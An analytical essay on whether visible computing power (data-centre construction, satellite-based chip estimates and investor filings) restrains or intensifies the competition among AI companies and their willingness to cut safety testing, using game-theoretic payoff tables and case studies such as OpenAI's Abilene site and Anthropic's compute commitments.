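# How visible computing power affects the race between AI companies

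## Why AI companies race and what computing power shows

The AI race is the competition among technology companies to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. The main American competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division builds Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. All of them need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run their models.

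Safety work takes time and chips too. A company that tests a model for three more months before release risks falling behind a rival. One argument is that the need for computing power has kept this pressure milder than it might have been, because data centres take years to fund and build, and rivals can see them being built. Whether this is right depends on why companies race and how much rivals can learn from seeing a data centre.

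### What a company gains by being first

A leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend that much, and three of them have little to show for it. Meta, by that account, has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, though its AI work seems to have paid off through better ad targeting. Companies therefore stand to gain different things from the race. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, so a better model brings them more customers. Google has search and cloud businesses to defend, and Musk can put Grok into Tesla's cars.

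Other gains from leading are common to all the companies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list what a first mover can usually expect, including a larger market share, customers who find it inconvenient to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. The three, who worked at OpenAI, concede that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since a latecomer can use the leader's research and learn from the leader's experience what customers want. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that the race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so readily that a leader who accelerates often speeds up its competitors too. That is a fair objection to treating the race as a sprint with a fixed end. It is a weaker objection to the worry about safety, because companies can race indefinitely just to stay ahead,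 and they have a reason to hurry as long as leading brings any benefit.

The prize only partly explains why companies race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes it from a second cause, which it calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe would hurt every company, but a company that speeds up considers only its own share of the danger it adds. Even a company with no interest in beating the others would therefore move faster than the companies would choose as a group.

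### The race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts safety effort because it expects rivals to gain if it does not. Askell and colleagues describe how one company can improve its expected place in the race by shortening its testing. This worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to shorten their own testing. Once every company has done so, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are riskier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it worried about late-stage development becoming this kind of race.

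Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally neglect safety to do so. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. They judged those pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers can hardly tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

The table shows the trap for two companies, A and B, which can each keep their safety effort or cut it. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

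| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safety effort, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by cutting it. If B cuts, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by cutting. A therefore does better by cutting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because each company would do better by breaking its word even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

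### When holding back can pay

The table leaves out the possibility that a serious accident hurts both companies, whichever one causes it. Suppose the expected loss from an accident is 2 for each company whenever at least one cuts. Then every payoff falls by 2 except those in the top left cell.

| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A cuts safety** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

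If B keeps its safety effort, A now does better by keeping its own (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If B cuts, A still does better by cutting (−1 rather than −2). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes: both companies keep their safety effort, or both cut it. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) says that players defect out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma, but only out of fear in a stag hunt.

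Askell and colleagues compare expected payoffs to find how sure A must be that B will keep its safety effort before A does better by keeping its own. If *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B keeps its effort, keeping is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to A, and cutting is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*). Keeping is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, keeping is never better, whatever the value of *p*.

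The size of the shared loss changed the game, and any loss above 1 would have changed it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes the same point about the starker choice of whether to build superintelligence. *W* is the value of winning, *D* is the size of the loss from catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the winner loses control of its system. If nobody builds, each side gets 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which falls below 0 once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. One commenter objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would make the threshold 50 percent. Two executives who agree about the risk can therefore be playing different games if they weigh winning against catastrophe differently.

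It is hard to say which game the real companies are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta saw no way for one laboratory to slow down alone, and chose the label in its headline. What the chief executives have said fits an assurance game better. At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. (An executive caught in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to give the same answer, so this is weak evidence.)

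The companies may have nothing to coordinate about, because they may all prefer racing to developing AI safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each. Only the accumulating risk of ruin makes this a dilemma. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, and two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Until the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent, both players prefer that neither choose safety, even if the public would prefer otherwise.

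### Chips, software and effective compute

In practice, compute means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. A company's compute stock is all the AI chips it owns or rents at a given time. Gan divides the uses of that stock into serving customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The same chips do all three jobs, so time they spend on safety testing can't go to serving customers or developing the next model.

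A company can therefore also speed up without buying anything. If it raises the share of its computing power that works on stronger models from a quarter to a half, it doubles its research compute without any new construction for outsiders to see.

Software matters as well as chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability; if a model that once took 100 units of compute now takes 50, efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a doubling time of about eight months for algorithmic efficiency, or 2.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues caution that their measure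 is simple, and that a fuller one would consider what models can do and how the gains vary with scale.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains its next model on three times as much compute, with methods twice as efficient, has 3 × 2 = 6 times the effective compute. A rival that added no chips would need methods six times as efficient to match that increase. Someone counting chips from outside would see the threefold increase in physical compute but not the twofold gain in efficiency.

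### The restraint argument

The case for thinking that compute has tempered the race has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A large lead in capability takes much more compute than rivals have.
2. Compute takes a long time to fund and build.
3. Rivals see a build-up coming and can answer it before it yields a decisive lead.
4. Therefore a secret sprint gains little, and caution costs less than it otherwise would.

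In the payoff tables, visible compute lowers the payoff from being the only company to cut safety and raises the payoff from being the only one to keep it. Replacing the 4 with 2.5 and the 0 with 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above turns it into an assurance game, even without a shared accident. Askell and colleagues list these two changes, low advantage and low exposure, among five conditions that favour cooperation. The other three are trust, a large shared gain from cooperating and a large shared loss from failing to. They add that repeated dealings help, since a company that cuts safety now can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But rivals can only retaliate against what they notice, and visible compute is supposed to help them notice.

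*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) both supports premise 1 and raises a problem for it. The study covers models that answer without long intermediate reasoning. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that developers share. But it also finds that developers differ by as much as 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability, which could outweigh a large difference in chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a company short of compute is unlikely to out-invent its richer rivals but may copy them. DeepSeek is the obvious test of premise 1, and AI systems that automate AI research could be a harder one.

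Past hardware delays are evidence for judging premise 2. These delays are partly financial, because nobody knows what the next round of spending will return. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the second phase of Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and that a thousandfold expansion would probably cost at least a thousand times more. Investors have good reason not to pay for that all at once. However, the premise covers only new chips, so it doesn't apply when a company reassigns chips it already has.

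Satellite images and company filings help test premise 3, as does what outsiders could tell in 2026 about the speed of research inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders can see a data centre more easily than they can tell what it is used for, because the same chips can serve customers one month and train a new model the next.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. If the prize for leading is large enough, a company may still cut corners to gain a lead of a few weeks. Formal models of races, including the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), are relevant here because they describe when a firm that can see its rival will hold back. The companies' record on their own safety promises is a more direct check because it shows what they did.

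### When seeing a rival build provokes more building

The same premises can also be a reason to race. If a lead requires compute, and compute takes years to build, a company that waits to see what comes of a rival's new data center will be years late. The prudent response is to order chips now, and perhaps more than the rival did.

In international relations, this pattern is called the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and all of them end up less secure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) discusses it alongside the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a feedback loop in which each decision to accelerate pushes others to do the same, though the players in their model are countries. For companies, *The End of AI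 Exponentiation* (2026) argues that competition for compute and competition between models reinforce each other. The importance of compute may also feed the loop, since *Is there "Secret Sauce"* offers it as one explanation for the rush to invest in compute. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

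Building more computing power doesn't necessarily lead a company to cut back on safety. A company might order chips in alarm but still run every planned test on its current model, because it knows that neither its new chips nor its rival's will be running for a year or two. Or the cost of the chips might push it to release early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) leans towards the more pessimistic view, at least for announcements of new capabilities, which it says pressure competitors to release quickly and shorten safety evaluations.

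The restraint argument is an unproven hypothesis about causes. A company may be cautious because it fears lawsuits, because its founders mean what they say, or because its model is not ready. Two companies that build at the same time may both be responding to the same customers. The argument also differs from the simpler claim that a chip shortage slows everyone down. A shortage can slow companies for years without making any of them more willing to spend an extra week on safety. Evidence for the restraint argument would have to show that companies cut safety less than they would have if they could not see each other's compute.

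## How long it takes to turn money into computing power

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running early training work by the end of September 2025, 16 months after crews began clearing the land. Its last two buildings probably opened in November 2026. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. The firm Crusoe built the data centre, and Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses there.

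Lead time is the time between deciding to add compute and having it running. It is unusually easy to follow at the Abilene site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the buildings from satellite images, permits and company statements. Press releases from Crusoe (2024) and the investors' lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis (*Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*, 2025), cover the early financing. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* reports when the expansion began.

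| Date | Milestone at Abilene | Months since clearing began |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Crews start clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| October 2024 | Crusoe and two investment firms announce a $3.4 billion joint venture | 5 |
| January 2025 | JPMorgan arranges a $2.3 billion construction loan | 8 |
| March 2025 | Work starts on six more buildings | 10 |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first racks of Nvidia chips | 13 |
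| September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 16 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 19 |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open (estimate) | 24 |
| September 2026 | Oracle reports that it has delivered six buildings | 27 |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open (estimate) | 29 |

### From bare land to the first training run

The stages overlapped. Crews were at work more than four months before Crusoe announced the money for the first two buildings. Investors took little risk because a large tenant had already signed a long lease on the whole project. The joint venture paid for the buildings but not for Oracle's chips. Epoch estimates that the first two buildings cost $7.8 billion, including their contents.

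Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, but the chipmaker also has to wait for high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, and for advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that packaging limited output in late 2024 and that memory did through 2025, the period in which Oracle was waiting for its first racks. Buyers also don't want chips too early, because they age quickly. Amazon typically buys servers "a few months" before a data centre opens (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*).

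According to filings that Lockwood collected, Building 1's shell took from June 2024 to May 2025, and the fitting-out lasted until September. That is a normal time for fitting-out. When Epoch AI dates a new site, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre, for the interior, the racks and the network. At Abilene the racks started to arrive before the fitting-out was complete, and Crusoe (2025) reported early training about three months later.

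Power is usually the slowest stage, but Abilene had a head start because a 200-megawatt substation, enough for the first two buildings, had stood on the site since 2022. Connecting a large data centre to the grid took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, and most manufacturers need two to four years to supply a large transformer. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas on site, which probably saves time but costs more, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A developer starting today on land with no substation could not count on taking only 16 months.

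### Whether bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, because a bigger purchase runs into a slower obstacle. (Epoch counts until the company deploys a model on the new hardware, so its figures run slightly longer than lead time as defined above.)

| What the company has to do | Rough investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
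| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Longer lead times also delay investment. Epoch expects investors to fund each step only after seeing what the models from the previous one earn, so when each step takes longer, they wait longer for that evidence. On the trend at the time of the essay, a trillion-dollar cluster would have appeared around 2030. Accounting for lengthening lead times, Epoch estimated around 2035.

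Abilene took another 13 months to go from one building to eight, a rate of about 14 months for a tenfold increase. That seems to fit the rule, but much of the extra time passed because crews started work on later buildings later. Epoch estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 took about as long to build as Building 1. Crusoe might have built all eight at the same time if it had had all the money and power at the outset.

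Build times vary widely at other sites. Five of the remaining Stargate sites should take roughly three years each, including one in Milam County, Texas, that is the same size as Abilene. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and Quartz (2026) reported a projection that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in 12 months. In its essay, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but its later table lists Hyperion as the world's largest data centre by January 2028.

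Growth in the total supply of compute has not yet slowed in the way the essay predicted. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and any slowing over that period is too small to be statistically significant. The growth was faster in 2023, about sixfold, because of the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that spending by the leading companies is growing faster than capacity, threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

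A slowdown may appear first at the largest single sites. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch's table shows Colossus 2 reaching the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit) in July 2026, and no larger site until October 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million in November 2027. The doubling time from Colossus 2 to Cedar Rapids is about ten months, so growth would slow but not stop. These plans could slip, and a fast builder could add a site that isn't in the table.

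### Whether money or hardware is the tighter limit

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt backed the plan.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, covers much of the lenders' loss. Lenders asked for 8.5 percent interest on the $4.5 billion of chip money without this protection, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, which the cloud company Fluidstack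 rents and passes on to Anthropic. Google backs Fluidstack's rent payments.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The deal also complicates its earlier argument about funding in steps. Lenders committed the full sum for the chips at the start. They release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so that there is always equipment to seize. Likewise, at Abilene, investors closed the financing for the second phase while the first was still waiting for power, according to Husch Blackwell, Crusoe's law firm. Neither the lenders nor the investors waited to see what the new compute would earn.

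Sites with power look scarcer than money. Bryant cites one research firm's finding that half the large data centre projects announced for 2026 had not started construction by October, and a Morgan Stanley forecast that American developers will be about a third short of the electricity they need through 2028. The bank's analysts think chipmakers are producing more chips than there are places to install them.

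The Information disagrees and calls capital the primary bottleneck, since a gigawatt can cost $50 billion. That may be right for the late 2020s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending by five of the biggest builders was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Capital is probably already the primary bottleneck for a company without a backer like Google or Broadcom. Anthropic is unusual because Google competes with it on models but still profits when Anthropic grows.

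### A company that decides today to double its compute

Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s and decides on December 5, 2026 to double that. It would need another data center like Abilene, which would cost about $31 billion. If it already had land, permits and power, and built at Abilene's pace, an eighth of the new compute would be running by April 2028, half by December 2028 and all of it by May 2029.

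How quickly a rival of the same size notices depends on how well outsiders can judge a building site. If the rival takes three months to notice and commit the same money, it finishes in August 2029. Until then, the first company never has more than a third more compute than its rival, and it has that much for only about a month. If the rival never responds, the first company ends up with twice as much.

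So far this is what the restraint argument predicts, but the result depends heavily on the assumption about power. If the first company has to wait four years for a grid connection, it gets nothing until the end of 2030, and a rival with a powered site overtakes it.

The example also flatters the company by calling this a sprint. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, worldwide compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year. A company that took 29 months to double would be falling behind, which is why the leaders keep several sites under construction at once. A rival's answer may be half built before there is anything to answer. (The same backlog means that compute would go on growing for years after an agreement to pause.)

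### Ways round the delay

In spring 2026 Anthropic ran short of compute as customers made use of agents, AI systems that work on a task for minutes or hours. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic began to count use at busy times more heavily against subscribers' limits. The shortage extended beyond Anthropic. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling but began to rise sharply, Second Thoughts reported, and demand from AI for memory chips was raising the price of laptops.

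*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced in May that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, the data centre that its rival xAI had built in Memphis. (Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February.) The deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 has slightly more computing power than two Abilene buildings, which had taken 19 months to build. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom would only begin to deliver computing power in 2027.

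Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. Anthropic's filing later put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

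Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that he explained renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic by saying that nobody he met at the company had set off his "evil detector", and that his own training had already moved to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's less flattering account that mismatched chips and slow connections to SpaceX's other data centres had made the site hard to use for Grok. Idle capacity on this scale is therefore somewhat accidental, and a company can't plan on a rival making the same mistake again.

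Small sites are a more ordinary remedy. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that by September the two companies were looking for data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects lagged. It would take more than 30 of these to match Abilene. Small sites suit serving customers better than training one enormous model, which works best with all the chips close together. Owners of existing data centres can also replace old chips with faster ones without new land or a new grid connection.

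By the end of the year there was surplus capacity to rent as well. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in November, and *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) relays brokers' accounts of AI developers trying to resell rented servers they did not need. One broker expected developers to rent out their chips between training runs. Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer, reported that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30 percent.

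The quickest way to add research compute is to move chips over from serving customers. According to Epoch's essay on lead times, the compute behind a company's largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if its total compute stock grows more slowly, as long as training takes a rising share. The company would lose sales, which will hurt if it is already rationing its customers. SpaceX has done the opposite. It now makes more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and Musk has sidelined projects of his own such as Grok Imagine, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

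### What waiting does to the race

Delay slows every company, but some more than others. OpenAI had signed for data centres early and aggressively, and by one estimate cited in Second Thoughts, it had twice as much future capacity under contract as Anthropic. Anthropic had ordered less, so it had to ration its customers and then pay a competitor $1.25 billion a month. The obvious lesson for executives is to order sooner, and to order more than they expect to need. The server surplus of late 2026 looks like the result of some companies doing this, although weaker demand would also produce a surplus.

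A company that holds back doesn't necessarily reduce the world's total compute. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and moved that capacity to other sites, while Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts.

Delay still has some safety benefit, even if no company changes its behaviour. If capabilities grow more slowly, safety researchers, including those outside the companies, have more time before the next model arrives.

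But scarcity may also discourage safety work inside the companies, because it makes tests more expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or roughly $8,400 a chip each month, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026). At that price, a company that uses 10,000 chips for three months of safety tests gives up about $250 million in rent. Executives do notice such sums, and Udinmwen reports that Musk warned his engineers that wasting chips was a firing offence. If rents fell 30 percent, the same tests would cost about $175 million.

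## What rivals can learn from data centres and company filings

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The equipment that removes this heat sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names this cooling equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large data centres.

Epoch AI publishes estimates for 99 data centre sites. Together the sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment itself. Rivals can read these estimates for free. The research firm SemiAnalysis also sells companies a data centre model that relies on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

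### How an outsider counts chips

The search for a data centre usually starts with a news report or a company announcement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers who had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

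Permits provide some of the information missing from the pictures. Backup generators burn diesel, so a developer normally needs an air quality permit, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers often install enough generators to run the whole site, so analysts can roughly estimate its peak power from their total capacity. This method is less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity is increasingly often much smaller than peak power.

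The analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

To estimate the computers' power use from a data centre's cooling capacity, analysts divide by the overhead, because power supplies and lights give off heat too. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model put the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

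Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre holds. Epoch infers the type from its estimates of who has bought which chips, and assumes a chip comes into use about three months after its sale. For example, Epoch assumes a Google data centre that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of Google's two most recent TPUs at the time. Epoch then calculates the number of chips by dividing the data centre's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the memory and networking.

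Sometimes a company discloses the number of chips in an announcement or a securities filing. Epoch can then estimate power from the chip count, rather than the other way round, and it trusts those estimates more.

Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, the range is about 71 to 140 megawatts. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data, so this comparison overstates the model's accuracy. The estimate depends heavily on the type of cooling. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

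The dataset is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. A rival could therefore know a lot about each giant site and still be unsure how much computing power a company has in total.

### Colossus 2, from megawatts to a training run

Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre in Memphis, was probably the largest site in the dataset in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its IT power at 946 megawatts.

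Epoch's estimate of 946 megawatts comes mostly from SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing, and less from satellite images. The filing described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips drawing 210 megawatts, a second of 110,000 drawing 220, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more drawing over 400. Together these come to at least 440,000 chips and about 830 megawatts, to which Epoch adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. The images helped to show that the expansion had happened. By mid-June the site had enough cooling for roughly 850 megawatts of IT power and enough electricity for roughly 900.

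A rival without the filing would have to estimate the number of chips from the data centre's power capacity in megawatts. The table shows this calculation and extends it to a 90-day training run.

| Step | Calculation | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | Cooling and permits | 946 MW | 680–1,320 MW |
| Chips | 946 MW ÷ 2.15 kW per chip | 440,000 | 300,000–650,000 |
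| Peak speed | 440,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 2.2 × 10²¹ per second | 1.4–3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 90-day run on the whole site | Peak speed × 7.8 million seconds × 35% | 6 × 10²⁷ operations | 3.4–10.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 90-day run on an unknown share of the site | The row above × a share from a quarter to all | None | 0.8–10.6 × 10²⁷ |

The first range uses Epoch's factor of 1.4. The others also assume, for illustration, that the rival knows the power per chip to within a factor of 1.2, the speed per chip to within 1.3, and the efficiency of the run to within 1.4. The estimate has to include efficiency because chips never sustain their theoretical peak for months, and 35 percent is a round guess. The ranges assume that the errors are independent and partly cancel, so the ranges widen more slowly than if every error went the same way.

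Mistaking the type of chip can cause a larger error than the table allows for. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that on November 6, 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, but it had replaced most of the Huawei chips in its earlier estimate with a mix of other types. A week earlier, Epoch had lowered its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100s to 2.3 million, after marking Meta as the speculative owner of the chips and changing the expected mix. The forecast that Cedar Rapids would hold 3.5 million by November 2027 therefore looks out of date.

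*Power & grid demand* lists Epoch's figures for training runs, the largest of which is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 90-day run on the whole of Colossus 2 would be about 12 times as large. If the share of the site used is also unknown, the run could be anywhere from less than twice to more than 20 times the size of Grok 4. An executive at a rival company would want to know where in that range it falls, because a run twice the size of Grok 4 would be nothing unusual, but one 20 times the size might be alarming.

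SpaceX's filing removes most of the doubt about the chips, but much less of the doubt about the training run. Even if rivals know the chips' peak speed exactly, they still don't know how efficiently the chips run or what share of the site the training run uses. Estimates for the run therefore span a nearly eightfold range, compared with more than twelvefold without the filing, and better satellite images would not narrow that range further.

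The estimate also went out of date quickly. Epoch's November 6 ranking put a 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead of Colossus 2. Epoch has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which makes Colossus 2 the largest again.

### What companies disclose to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file an S-1, a prospectus that describes its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, includes the standard warning that its contents are incomplete and may change. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) counted between $542 billion and $567 billion of future commitments in the original filing. An amendment a week later put purchase and lease obligations at $895.4 billion, and another on November 10 raised the figure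 to $900.9 billion. Some of the increase from the original filing may come from differences in what was counted.

The payment dates are more useful to a rival than the total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending just under $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If that figure is roughly comparable to the $70.7 billion, its spending will rise by at least 75% within a year, even without new commitments.

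Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Rivals can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic plans to keep growing. They can also see that slowing down would be expensive, since Anthropic would still have to pay for idle chips.

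The dollar value of a contract is a poor guide to the number of chips, because contracts run for anything from one year to 20 and cover different mixtures of hardware, buildings and power. Announcements sometimes give gigawatts, which are easier to compare. In a funding statement published by the investor GIC, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom. Companies publicise their future compute because customers and investors want to know that they will have enough.

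OpenAI's plans have reached the public less formally. Parekh relays The Information's report that OpenAI forecasts spending about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year. OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and September 2026, on top of the one or two it already had. Plans are much easier to abandon than contracts, so OpenAI's figures are a less reliable guide to what it will build than Anthropic's obligations are to what Anthropic will build. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show that close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

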